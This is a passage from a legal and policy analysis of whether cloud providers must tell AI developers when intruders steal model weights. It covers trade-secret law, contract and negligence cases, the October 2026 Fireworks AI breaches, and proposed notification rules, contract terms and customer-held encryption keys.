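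Weights are easier to protect than other secrets in one respect, because a developer can point to one exact file. Mayer Brown's *The Rise of Trade Secret Litigation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the owner must describe the secret with reasonable particularity in court. The software company Applied Predictive Technologies lost an appeal in January 2026 because it had not clearly defined and substantiated the 14 secrets it accused a competitor of taking, according to WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026).

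### A claim against the thief

Under the DTSA, a person misappropriates a trade secret if they acquire it when they know, or have reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means, such as theft or electronic espionage. Copying the model is enough, so the developer in Case A would not have to prove that the thieves ran it. A court can order the thieves to stop using the model and to pay the developer for its losses, plus any profits they made that those losses don't already count. If they acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can award up to twice that amount in addition.

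The theft may also be a crime. US law sets a maximum prison sentence of 10 years for ordinary trade secret theft and 15 years for theft meant to benefit a foreign government.

The provider in the worked case has not misappropriated the weights. It received them with the developer's permission, and being robbed is not "disclosing" or "using" a secret in any natural sense. The EU directive similarly defines an infringer as someone who has unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed a secret. Neither law requires a company to report the theft of a secret it holds for someone else. In the United States, the developer could sue unnamed defendants and ask the court for a subpoena for the provider's logs, but it would first need a reason to suspect a theft.

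The DTSA gives individuals immunity from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer at the provider could therefore take evidence of the theft to the FBI, even if it revealed confidential details of the provider's systems. The immunity does not cover sending the same evidence to the developer.

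### What delay costs

Prompt notice matters most if the developer wants to recover the copy. The DTSA allows a court to order the seizure of stolen material without warning the person who has it, but only in extraordinary circumstances. Among other things, the developer must show that:

- the person would evade or ignore an ordinary court order
- immediate and irreparable injury will occur without a seizure
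- the person actually possesses the secret and the property to be seized
- the person would destroy, move or hide the material if warned

The developer must also say where the material is, as far as it reasonably can. Just after the theft in Case A, the only stolen copy may be on a rented server whose address appears in the provider's network records. A few months later, the thieves could have copies in several countries. The DTSA covers foreign thieves if they commit part of the theft in the United States, but American officers cannot simply seize a server abroad. Even with prompt notice, seizure would probably work in only a minority of cases.

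If the thieves post the weights online, the weights may no longer be a trade secret. The thieves would still be liable, but the developer would find it much harder to stop anyone else. Suppose the thieves sell a copy to a rival, and the developer gets an injunction against that rival in an EU court. If someone else then publishes the weights and the rival had no part in it, the rival can ask the court to lift the injunction.

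The developer may also need to warn companies that received the weights innocently. Under the DTSA, a company that uses a stolen secret is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the secret was stolen. A letter from the developer could give it that knowledge, but a developer that doesn't know about the theft can't send one. In the EU, a company that used the secret in good faith can ask to pay compensation instead of stopping, if stopping would cause it disproportionate harm. Its case for disproportionate harm gets stronger as it builds more products on the model.

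Delay has less effect on the deadline for suing the thief. A DTSA claim expires three years after the owner discovered the theft or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. If intruders copy the weights in March 2026 and the developer first hears of it in March 2030, it normally has until March 2033 to sue. But if a rival released a model in January 2027 that made the same peculiar mistakes, the rival could argue that the developer should have investigated then, and that the claim therefore expired in January 2030. Continued use of the weights does not restart the three years, because the DTSA treats a continuing misappropriation as a single claim.

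Other deadlines may be stricter. WilmerHale warns in its bulletin that the time limits for state and federal claims can start on different dates. The EU directive caps the period at six years but lets each member state decide when it starts. In New York, the period for a contract claim generally starts when the contract is breached, even if the customer does not know, so the developer's claim against a provider that stayed silent could expire before its claim against the thief.

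Evidence can disappear before any of these claims expires, because companies routinely delete old logs. Without the provider's records, the developer might have to show that a rival's model contains its work. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* discusses this difficulty in xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI, which involved allegations that two people had copied xAI's source code. The law firm doubts that anyone without deep access to the defendant's systems could establish whether stolen code contributed to a model. A record of two terabytes leaving the provider's network would be much more direct evidence of a theft. A judge dismissed xAI's suit in June 2026 without leave to amend, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. xAI has appealed, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret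 lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Negligence and the Silverpop case

To win a negligence suit against the provider, the developer must show that the provider owed it a duty of care, broke that duty and caused it harm. The main obstacle is the economic loss rule, under which a contracting party whose loss is purely financial must generally sue under the contract, where the parties could have agreed who would bear the risk. Copying weights injures nobody and leaves the original file intact, so the developer's loss is purely financial.

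In *Silverpop Systems, Inc. v. Leading Market Technologies, Inc.* (2016), the Eleventh Circuit considered this kind of claim from a company whose confidential data was exposed in a break-in at its host. Silverpop sent marketing emails for Leading Market Technologies (LMT) and stored its list of 495,591 addresses. In November 2010, hackers reached the data of 110 Silverpop customers, including LMT. The hackers had created export files, but Silverpop said nobody could confirm that the files had left its network, as in Case C. LMT argued that the list was now worthless because no reasonable business would buy it.

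The trial court ruled for Silverpop, and the appeals court adopted its reasoning. The negligence claim failed because LMT had no evidence of the standard of care in Silverpop's industry. It also failed under the economic loss rule, because Silverpop's duty to protect the list came from the contract's confidentiality clause.

LMT's contract claim also failed because the contract excluded consequential damages, meaning losses beyond the value of the service itself. The court treated the list's lost value as consequential because LMT had paid for email marketing, and safe storage of the list "was not the purpose of the agreement".

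A developer could distinguish its case from LMT's on some points. It could cite other providers' notification promises as evidence of industry practice and argue that safe storage is a large part of what a cloud customer pays for. LMT also complained about Silverpop's security, not about a failure to notify. But a court might well say that any duty to notify comes from the contract, so the economic loss rule applies again. Winning the argument about safe storage would not help much either if the contract expressly excludes liability for the value of the customer's content, as AWS's does.

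The decision applies Georgia law and is unpublished, so it does not bind other courts. A developer that licensed its weights to a bank might have no contract with the bank's cloud provider, and so no liability cap to overcome. But the developer would have to persuade a court that the provider owed a duty of care to a company it may not have known about.

### Late notice as a breach of contract

Customers have had more success when the contract promised notice. Blackbaud hosted donor data for charities and schools and promised to notify them of any breach within 72 hours. In 2020 an attacker spent several months in its systems and copied customer data. Blackbaud announced the breach that July and told customers they did not need to do anything. In September it disclosed that the attacker might have accessed unencrypted bank details and Social Security numbers.

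Insurers that had covered the costs of 97 customers sued Blackbaud, alleging among other things that its notice was late. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived the contract claims in *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc.* (2026). The insurers had not appealed the dismissal of their negligence claims.

The ruling allows the case to continue, and Blackbaud can still rely on any damages limits in its contracts. The insurers are seeking just over $2 million that they paid for expenses such as investigators, lawyers and notification letters. A developer with a similar clause could try to recover the cost of investigating a theft, but the court did not address whether it could recover the value of a stolen model.

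### When silence becomes concealment

A provider that deliberately hides a theft has a weaker defence than one that is careless. According to the law firm Thompson Coburn, the economic loss rule does not bar claims for intentional wrongs such as fraud. Many states also refuse to enforce contract terms that limit liability for fraud. But to prove fraudulent concealment, the developer must show that the provider intended to defraud it and had a duty to disclose the theft.

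Businesses generally have no duty to volunteer information to each other. Trustees and lawyers do, because they have a special relationship with the people they serve, but a cloud provider that sells computing power on ordinary commercial terms probably has no such relationship with a developer. The developer could compare the provider to a warehouse that must look after its customers' goods, but US courts have mostly rejected this comparison in data breach cases, partly because the customer still has its data.

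The developer has a better argument in California, where courts may find a duty to disclose between parties to a transaction when only one of them knows an important fact and the other can't reasonably discover it. A provider is in that position if its logs contain the only evidence of a theft.

The developer would also have to meet the test for concealment during a contract that the California Supreme Court set out in *Rattagan v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2024). A lawyer who had acted as Uber's legal representative in Argentina alleged that Uber exposed him to criminal charges by hiding its plans to launch there. The court held that such a claim can succeed if the plaintiff can prove it independently of the contract and the concealment creates a risk of harm beyond what the parties reasonably contemplated when they signed.

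A provider would argue that both parties anticipated theft, since their contract limits liability for it. The developer could reply that it accepted the risk of a break-in, but not the risk that the provider would discover one and hide it. The developer's argument seems better, but it works only against deliberate concealment. A provider that stayed silent because its lawyers honestly believed it had no duty to notify the developer may not have intended to defraud anyone.

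The developer's position is stronger if the provider has made a false statement. In *Silverpop*, the court recognised an exception to the economic loss rule for negligent misrepresentation, but LMT had not brought that claim. If a developer asks in writing whether anyone has broken into its hosts and the provider carelessly answers no, the developer may be able to sue over the answer. This gives developers a good reason to ask regularly.

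### Protective steps the developer cannot take

Damages awarded years later would not make up for the developer's lost chance to act in the first days after the theft. The developer's most urgent task is to replace passwords, access keys and other credentials that the intruders could have read from the hosts. If it doesn't know about the theft, it may leave the intruders with working keys. After intruders stole credentials from the AI hosting company Fireworks AI in October 2026, the company notified affected customers and worked on revoking the credentials, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

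The developer would also need to check for tampering, since intruders who control a host can often change files as well as copy them. It can compare finished weights with a copy stored elsewhere. But if the intruders altered the training data, every later checkpoint may be affected, and the developer would have to return to one from before the break-in. To do that, it needs to know when the intruders arrived. Unless it is told of the break-in, the developer may not notice the tampering, which Gold warns can take weeks or months to show and can look like normal variation in a model's answers.

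A developer that has not been told of the theft also cannot warn the authorities. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US government's readiness for AI-related threats, uses the theft of a powerful model's weights as one of its scenarios. Officials could warn likely targets of attacks that use the stolen model, but only if someone told them about the theft.

If the developer knew that thieves had the weights, it might also change its release plans. For example, if it was withholding a model that is good at hacking until software companies had fixed the flaws the model can find, it could give those companies access sooner. It might also stop using the affected hosts. Without notice, it might load its next model onto machines that the intruders still control.

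## The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026

Fireworks AI runs AI models for other companies and lets them train their own versions. In October 2026 intruders broke into its systems twice and reached files that included some customers' unfinished models. Fireworks was in both positions of the worked case, because its customers relied on it as their cloud provider and it rented machines from another cloud provider, where the second break-in began.

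Founded in 2022, Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, according to Greig. Its customers include the workspace app Notion, the coding company Cursor and the legal software firm Harvey, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Claims Journal.

### The two break-ins

On October 6, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's account that draws on the company's bulletins, reports that the intruder had reached keys and tokens that a limited number of customers had stored with Fireworks so that their programs could log in to other services. When Fireworks published its first bulletin on October 9, it had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models, datasets or training data. By mid-November it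 had still not explained how the intruder got the credentials.

The second break-in began on October 23, when intruders attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they used that provider to reach the machines and run their own workload. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that this breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

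Fireworks notified law enforcement and hired Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In a second bulletin, on November 9, Fireworks linked the attack to a criminal group that steals access to language models and resells it, which is known as LLMjacking. The victim pays for the computing that the thieves sell. Greig cites findings by Google's security teams that these charges have exceeded $100,000 in a single day. The intruders may therefore have wanted Fireworks' computing power more than its customers' models, but they also reached some of the models.

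### The incomplete models

According to the November bulletin, the investigation found that the intruders had accessed customers' account and billing information. For a limited set of accounts, they had also reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", where "secrets" means stored keys and passwords. A month earlier, Fireworks had seen no sign that anyone had touched customers' models.

Reports differ on which break-in exposed the models. Bloomberg attributes their exposure to the early October breach. David and Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) both draw on the bulletin, and both mention the models before the second break-in. But Seyfferth's German report, *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (2026), associates the model weights with the second break-in, and Greig mentions datasets and "other AI-related data" directly after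 describing that break-in. 杨's Chinese summary, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), lists everything the intruders reached without dividing it between the two break-ins.

The first breach is the more likely source, judging by the order in which those who read the bulletin most closely present it. But Fireworks also wrote that the second breach led to "additional customer data impact", which could include more models.

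For a customer whose model was involved, it matters which breach the intruders used to reach it. Fireworks issued its public bulletin 34 days after discovering the misuse in the first breach and 16 days after discovering it in the second. If the intruders reached the model in the second breach, some of the evidence may be in the logs of a cloud provider with which the customer has no contract.

"Incomplete" is ambiguous too. It could describe a checkpoint saved partway through training, which usually still runs, or a copy that lacks some of a finished model's files, which probably won't. David and 杨 both refer to incomplete model weights, which suggests that the files contained at least some of the weights, but this fits either reading.

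The loss was probably smaller than in the worked case. Fireworks mainly serves open models, whose weights anyone can download, so a customer that fine-tunes one has only its own changes to keep secret. Those changes can still be valuable, particularly if the customer trained on records that its competitors don't have.

### How the news reached customers

Most of the dates below come from the companies involved. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives the company's timeline, and Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes its investigation. The details of Uber's notice come from David and from a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Uber Says US Drivers’ License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026).

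| Date | Who told whom | Subject of the notice |
|---|---|---|
| October 9 | Fireworks to Uber | Use of stolen credentials on Uber's account |
| October 9 | Fireworks to the public | Misuse of internal credentials to reach customers' keys and tokens |
| October 30 | Cursor to its users | A tampered program in Cursor's extension marketplace |
| November 2 | Fireworks to Notion | Access to a small dataset |
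| November 6 | Fireworks to Notion | Possible access to customer data |
| November 8 | Fireworks to Notion | The final list of affected data |
| November 9 | Notion to its customers | Access to chat transcripts |
| November 9 | Fireworks to the public | Both breaches, including the incomplete models |
| November 10 | Uber to drivers and state attorneys general | Access to drivers' personal information |

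Uber's case shows how much a few days can matter. Fireworks found the misuse on October 6, the intruder accessed Uber's data on October 7, and Fireworks told Uber on October 9. Uber cut its data connections to Fireworks that same day. The data was in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks to use. David reports that Uber's alerts never went off because the intruder logged in with valid credentials. Like the developer in the worked case, Uber apparently saw nothing unusual until its provider contacted it.

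A call from Fireworks to Uber on October 6 might have saved the drivers' data. Fireworks may not have known that day which customers' systems the credentials could open. But warning every customer at risk before working out the details would have given Uber a chance to cut the connection in time.

Uber's data was also outside the systems that Fireworks ran. A contract clause like Google's, which covers only data on systems the provider manages or controls, might not have required notice. A developer that gives its provider a key to storage elsewhere would want the clause to cover all the data accessible with that key.

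Notion learned of the breach later and in stages. On the evening of November 2, Fireworks told it that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which Notion found to be synthetic test data with no customer information. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted all its data at Fireworks on November 4. On November 6, Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved after all. On November 8, it gave Notion the dataset, which contained transcripts of chats with Notion's AI assistant, and Notion contacted the affected customers the next day. By Notion's count, the incident affected fewer than 1 percent of workspaces.

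If the dataset in the first of these notices was wholly synthetic, it contained no personal data, so neither California's breach statute nor the GDPR required Fireworks to report the breach. Fireworks reported it anyway, perhaps because its contract with Notion covered all customer data, or perhaps because it could not tell that the data was synthetic and wanted to be safe. Either reason would also lead a provider to report the theft of weights.

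But the notice on November 2 also gave Notion the wrong impression of how serious the breach was. If Notion had relied on the notice alone, it would have lost four days. Notion instead disconnected at once, though by then any copying had already happened. A developer told only that intruders reached "a small set of data" should probably expect later reports to increase that amount.

Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area holding records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, which users had allowed Cursor to use for training models. Cursor says that Fireworks exposed the key and that an attacker used it to copy data. A few of the records contained passwords and keys that Cursor had failed to remove, and the attacker used these to get further into Cursor's internal tools, including some archived source code. On October 29 the attacker put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code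 extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users may have received it.

Cursor says that its own monitoring detected the unauthorised activity and that it then deactivated the key. An earlier warning might have limited the damage, depending on when the attacker first used the key and when Fireworks knew the key was exposed. Training files can contain leftover credentials like this one, so a developer needs notice when the files are exposed, even if it considers the data worthless to competitors.

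Uber, Notion and Cursor all trace their incidents to Fireworks, but David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three.

The customers whose models were involved have not come forward in the same way. According to Greig, Fireworks notified all the affected accounts, which would include theirs. 杨 wrote on November 11 that Fireworks was still contacting affected customers one by one, telling them what the intruders had reached and advising them how to respond. If both are right about the models, their owners heard of the loss from the company that stored them, though it is unclear how soon.

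### The cloud provider behind Fireworks

The relationship between Fireworks and its outside cloud provider most closely resembles the worked case. Fireworks kept its development machines on the provider's infrastructure, and intruders broke into that infrastructure and reached Fireworks' files from there. Greig, Bloomberg and 杨 do not name the provider or say whether or when it warned Fireworks.

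杨 reports that Fireworks detected the intrusion on October 24, the day it happened, so it may have done so without the provider's help. The intruders went on to run a workload on Fireworks' machines, which gave Fireworks activity to detect. If they had stayed in the provider's storage system and copied the disks, Fireworks' own tools might have recorded nothing.

Fireworks' customers were one step further away, since a company with files on those machines depended on Fireworks to learn of the break-in and pass on the news. Under the GDPR, this chain of notices would cover any personal data in the files. For weights without personal data, each notice would depend on a separate contract, and the customer would be a party to only one of them.

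### Driver's licences and model files in public records

The clearest public evidence of harm to Fireworks' customers comes from Uber's breach notices, which were required because state breach laws cover driver's licence numbers. Bot Mutiny counted about 7,870 people in three states from the first reports, and Reuters reported about 1,873 in Rhode Island. By mid-November Uber had not given a total. The public notices include the date Uber learned of the breach and the date it established that the intruder had accessed personal information (October 13). They also offer drivers free credit monitoring if they enrol within 90 days.

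The notice on the California Attorney General's website did not name Fireworks or list the data involved. The news site TechCrunch reported both, and Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* reports that Uber confirmed the provider's identity. The notice is dated 32 days after Fireworks contacted Uber and 28 days after Uber's own finding on October 13. Whether Uber met California's 30-day limit could therefore depend on which date counts as discovery and whether Uber needed extra time to establish the scope of the breach.

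The public record on the models is little more than the phrase "incomplete models" in the company's bulletin. It does not show how many accounts lost model files, how large the models were or whether the intruders kept usable copies. A filing like Uber's would be surprising, because no state's breach law lists model weights. The frontier AI laws probably would not have led to one either, since most models that companies fine-tune on such a service are likely far below the computing threshold.

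Insurers, regulators and researchers can use state filings to count breaches of driver's licence data, but nobody can count thefts of models this way. A legislature that wanted to know how often cloud providers lose models would have to rely on what companies choose to publish. Hugging Face likewise announced its July breach itself, and disclosed that the intruders had reached internal datasets and credentials.

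### What the case leaves unknown

Fireworks told its customers more than the breach statutes required, but its reasons are unclear. Its contracts with Uber, Notion and Cursor may have promised notice of any incident, or it may have wanted to keep their trust. It also had to report some of the losses. Intruders took models, secrets and datasets from the same limited set of accounts, and some of the datasets may have contained personal data. The breach therefore resembles Case B more than Case A, and is weak evidence of what a provider would do if intruders copied only weights.

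After Fireworks disclosed the breaches, Uber cut its data connections to the company, Notion stopped using it to run open models, and Cursor moved all its model traffic elsewhere. Bloomberg reported that Fireworks was then in talks to raise money at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion. Another provider that held the only evidence of a theft might see these consequences and keep quiet.

Only breaches that become public can be studied, and these are disproportionately the ones that intruders give away by running up bills, publishing malware or demanding a ransom. LLMjacking tends to be noticed because somebody has to pay for the computing. A state intelligence agency that slowly copied a model and left would create no such signs. One provider's disclosure of two conspicuous breaches is therefore a poor guide to how often providers disclose breaches that are harder to notice.

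Some security flaws are found only because someone looks for them. Suppose a security researcher rents a machine from a cloud provider and finds a flaw that lets them open other customers' files, including a developer's. The researcher isn't a thief, but the developer would want to know whether anyone else had used the flaw to get in.

The law might not entitle the developer to an answer. If the files the researcher opened contained personal data, the cloud provider would probably have to notify the developer under the GDPR, because the researcher used the flaw, unlike anyone in the EDPB's web hosting example. If the files contained only weights, the provider could fix the flaw without ever telling the developer, unless its contract required otherwise.

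## Ways to make providers tell developers, and their costs

Legislatures could amend breach laws or AI laws to require cloud providers to report break-ins to developers. A developer can also write the duty into its contract, or use encryption and special hardware to depend less on the provider's notice. The table applies the five questions about notification duties to a strong version of each remedy.

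| | Breach law | AI law | Contract | Developer's keys and hardware checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What information is covered? | All customer data | Frontier model weights | Anything on the affected systems | Whatever the developer encrypts |
| What must have happened? | Access to the data | Access to the weights | Compromise of a host or administrator account | An odd request for a key, or a failed hardware check |
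| How sure must the holder be? | Reason to believe it | Reason to believe it | Reasonable suspicion | The provider makes no judgement |
| Who gives notice? | Any business that holds data for another | The cloud provider, then the developer | The cloud provider | The developer's own key server |
| Who receives it? | The customer | The developer, then the state | The customer | The developer |

The first three remedies help only if the provider notices the intruders.

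### Extending the custodian's duty to all customer data

The shortest amendment would add model weights to California's definition of personal information, as the legislature once did with genetic data. But the same definition governs the notices that owners send to individuals, so a developer would have to work out which Californians a stolen file of weights was about. It would be better to leave the definition alone and give custodians a separate duty. The new clause might read:

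> A business that stores or processes data for a customer must notify the customer within 72 hours of discovering facts that give it reason to believe an unauthorised person has accessed the data. Control of a machine counts as access to all data on it. A business discovers a fact when it knows the fact or would have known it with reasonable diligence. The notice must identify the affected machines and data as far as the business can. This duty applies to anything the customer places or creates on the business's systems, whether or not it concerns an individual.

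In Case A, the clause covers the weights because the developer created them on the provider's machines. If an engineer sees the transfer in the network records at noon on Monday, the provider must tell the developer by noon on Thursday. Nobody has to decide whether the weights contain personal data. In Case B, the notice must mention the weights as well as the users' logs. In Case C, the provider must give notice even without proof of copying, because the intruders controlled the hosts. State breach laws normally protect residents, so the legislature would also have to say which customers the clause protects. It could choose companies with their main office in the state.

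A narrower clause could cover only weights, but they are hard to define for this purpose. SB 53's definition, a numerical parameter that training adjusts, covers the weights of a spam filter as well as those of a frontier model. Adding a computing threshold would exclude most of the fine-tuned models that companies keep with hosts like Fireworks. Even with a workable definition, a provider that stores encrypted files may not know which are weights.

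Security standards do not yet settle the definition. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used standards with the needs of AI training and finds that the standards do not define weights and checkpoints as critical data. NIST, the US standards agency, is writing AI supplements to its general security controls. The supplements list model weights among the components they address, but they do not yet give a definition that a court could apply to a disputed file.

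Covering all customer data avoids the problem but produces more notices. The Sedona Conference limits its model law to personal information, partly because it fears that people will stop reading notices. It complains that the typical letter is vague and tells recipients not to panic, so they learn to do nothing. This objection is weaker for notices between businesses, because a developer has staff who can act on a list of affected machines, and the draft clause requires one. But a provider whose shared hosts serve thousands of small companies would have to write to all of them, and many would not know what to do with the information.

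The Sedona Conference would also exempt encrypted data, unless the holder later learns that someone has defeated the encryption. That exemption suits notices to consumers better than notices to developers, so the draft clause omits it. The developer usually knows better than the provider where the keys are and who might have them, and a thief may keep an encrypted checkpoint for months in the hope of stealing the key.

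The United Kingdom is considering a duty that does not depend on the type of data. Under its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, data centres and certain digital and managed service providers would have to send the authorities a full report of an incident within 72 hours. They would then have to take reasonable steps to identify the UK customers it is likely to harm, and notify them as soon as reasonably practicable (Mayer Brown, 2026). Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* says the bill covers incidents merely capable of having a significant impact. The theft of weights could therefore qualify even if the service keeps running, a case the US bank rule does not cover.

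The developer in Case A would benefit only if it counted as a UK customer and the theft counted as significant. It would also learn of the theft after the authorities, because the provider's duty to tell customers starts once it has filed its full report. Telling the authorities first makes some sense for a power cut, when the provider may need days to work out who is affected, but when the provider already knows whose files the intruders copied, the developer loses up to three days for no good reason.

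The bill was not yet law in late November 2026. It was due to return to the House of Lords on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). In *UK Cyber Security Bill* (2026), Baker McKenzie expects it to take full effect by 2028, after consultation and secondary legislation. The secondary legislation could still cover models. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment in October on learning from AI cyber security incidents and plans to follow it with further rules.

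### Reporting model theft before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena would make model theft reportable even if it causes no harm. Their general test is whether a report is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. They think the category of reportable incidents can be wide if the reports are short, but would limit more burdensome disclosures to narrow categories. If a full report would interfere with the response to an incident, the developer could send a simple notice and add the details once the incident is over or officials ask. They also want clear confidentiality rules and a regulator that can adjust the list of incidents as it gains experience.

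*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the research institute IAPS, similarly recommends that AI companies and governments share information about near misses as well as incidents. It gives the example of OpenAI, which did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, with no link to a foreign government. A company can easily get that judgement wrong in the first weeks. A duty to notify regardless of harm or motive would remove the company's discretion.

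In Case A, the developer still would not know about the theft, and Arnold and Llerena do not propose a duty on cloud hosts. A legislature could add one sentence requiring any company that stores a frontier model's weights to tell the developer within 24 hours of having reason to believe that an unauthorised person has accessed them. The developer's own reporting period would start when it received that notice. Without the harm requirement, the developer would have to report Case A to California within 15 days of the notice and to New York within 72 hours.

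The provider could also report directly to the state, which would let officials check that the developer had reported too. But the provider should tell the developer first, since the developer can change its keys and knows what a thief could do with the model. The state could then warn others. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to pass information to vulnerable companies, which here would include other developers that use the same provider.

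Few customers train frontier models, and each could tell its provider in writing which accounts hold covered weights. This would address the objection a provider may raise that it doesn't know which customers these are. But the provider would then have a list of its most valuable targets, which an intruder with a staff account might find. The list would be less useful to a thief if it named accounts instead of individual machines.

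Police may also want a delay. Investigators learn more about intruders who don't know that anyone is watching, and a developer that suddenly moves its files may scare them off. When intruders were reading email in Microsoft's cloud in 2023, British officials had to weigh shutting down the compromised systems against leaving them running to study the attack, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents.

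Delay is riskier when intruders are after weights, because they need to complete only one copy. A rule like California's, which lets police delay notice with no limit in days, could defeat the purpose of the notice. The law could let police hold back public announcements for as long as they need, but require a written request to delay the developer's notice, for perhaps 48 hours at a time. A developer can keep the breach secret more easily than a million consumers can. It could also help the police by moving its next checkpoint elsewhere while leaving the old files in place.

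A duty limited to frontier models would protect perhaps a few dozen companies. That limit is reasonable if the aim is public safety, but the duty wouldn't protect a small firm whose only valuable asset is a fine-tuned model.

### Contract terms on hosts, accounts and logs

A contract can tie notice to the provider's systems instead of the customer's data. That suits both sides, because the provider knows which of its machines intruders have compromised but often not what is on them. A developer might ask for these terms:

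- notice within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion that an intruder controls a host, storage system, management network or administrator account that serves the developer
- a first notice by telephone to one of two named people, with a number agreed in advance for calling back
- a statement of what the provider knows and does not know, followed by updates and prompt corrections
- preservation of host, network and administrator logs for a year, with copies of the parts that concern the developer
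- no cap on liability for deliberately withholding a notice

A clause that mentions only "customer data" or "hosts" might not cover the management network, which connects the small controllers and administration software that staff use to start, update and repair servers. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends protecting this network at the highest level, because a compromise there can spread across a whole cluster.

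The 2023 Microsoft intrusion shows why logs belong in the contract. Intruders whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read government departments' email. The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, using detailed access logs that Microsoft sold at the time as part of a premium package. Microsoft notified the Commerce Department a week later. It first dated the theft of Commerce's data to June 21, but later logs showed that the intruders had got in on June 6. Commerce could not check for itself, because it had no premium licence and Microsoft had not collected its earlier logs.

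The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to customers' business data, including their own access, give customers those logs for free, and keep them for at least six months. It also recommended that providers keep records for the systems guarding their own most sensitive keys until at least two years after each key expires. Logs of access to its data would have helped Commerce a great deal. They would help less in the worked case, because software that records ordinary file requests may miss an intruder who reads memory from the host. The developer should therefore ask for the host's security records as well.

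The board also recommended that providers be open about what they do not know and correct their mistakes promptly. In September 2023 Microsoft published an account of how the intruders had probably obtained the key. It soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of that account, but did not correct it for more than six months, during which customers believed that Microsoft had found the flaw.

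Advice on contracts often omits a right to be told of a breach. Gold suggests that vendor agreements cover supply chain compromises and require the vendor to cooperate after an incident affecting shared AI resources. *The bar CISOs should set for AI infrastructure*, by the cloud provider CoreWeave, lists seven questions for security chiefs to ask before signing. They include who is responsible for securing model weights and whether the provider will send its monitoring data to the customer's own security tools. None is about whether the provider would tell the customer about a break-in on its hosts.

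A 24-hour deadline will produce false alarms. These matter less under a contract than under a statute, because each developer can decide how many to accept and can exclude trivial events such as failed logins. Even a poor first notice is useful. The one Fireworks sent to Notion understated the breach but still prompted Notion to disconnect.

Genuine notices can also look fake. Some victims of the 2023 intrusion ignored Microsoft's messages because they took them for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought an email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he changed it without using the link, and learned from the FBI only a month later that intruders had been in his account. Business Quarter reports that 46 percent of UK adults in a survey for Exclaimer, which sells email software, had doubted whether a message was genuine. Criminals could exploit a new notification duty by sending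 false warnings that ask for passwords, which is why the provider and developer would agree on a telephone number beforehand.

A telephone call is also less likely to alert the intruders, who might be able to read the developer's messages on the compromised hosts. The two companies can then agree on when to cut off access. If the developer replaced one key at a time, the intruders might notice and take whatever they could still reach.

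The provider may worry about exposing its other customers, since logs from a shared host can show who else uses it and what they were doing. After a 2023 intrusion, legal and contractual limits restricted what Microsoft could tell the government about victims, and at first it could not give agencies the names of employees whose personal accounts the intruders had reached. But a notice to the developer need not name anyone else, and the provider can remove other customers' entries from the logs it shares. The problem largely disappears when the developer rents whole machines.

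Even the largest developers may be unable to bargain for these terms, which is an argument for legislation. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026), a policy brief from a US think tank, argues that even the organisations building the most consequential AI systems cannot demand transparency from their infrastructure providers, and that scarce computing power may lead customers to put access ahead of security. It also cites Oracle's communications about an incident in 2025 as an example of how companies can refuse to acknowledge incidents when no policy obliges them to.

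The brief may underestimate the bargaining power of a customer that spends tens of billions of dollars, and outsiders can't see the private terms such a customer gets. But even if the largest customers get what they want, the argument for leaving the matter to bargaining is weak. A small developer has to accept the standard terms, and it may rent from one of the newer AI clouds, which the Atlantic Council warns may have less mature security operations. A statute that requires what large customers already receive would cost their providers little. The people whom a stolen model might be used to attack also take no part in the negotiation, so a developer may settle for less protection than they would want.

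### Keys the developer holds and hardware that proves its state

A developer can encrypt its stored weights with a key that it keeps on its own premises. The provider's machines need the key to run the model, so each must request it from the developer's key server, which records every request. A request at an odd hour, or from a machine the developer never rented, is a warning that doesn't depend on the provider.

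The developer gets no such warning when someone copies the encrypted file, because copying it requires no key. Once a machine has the key and has loaded the weights into ordinary memory, intruders on the host can read them there without requesting the key again. In Case A, customer-held keys alone might therefore neither prevent the theft nor reveal it.

Confidential computing, which encrypts memory against the host, can close that gap. It comes with a way for the hardware to prove its state, called attestation:

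1. When the protected part of the machine starts, the chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded there.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
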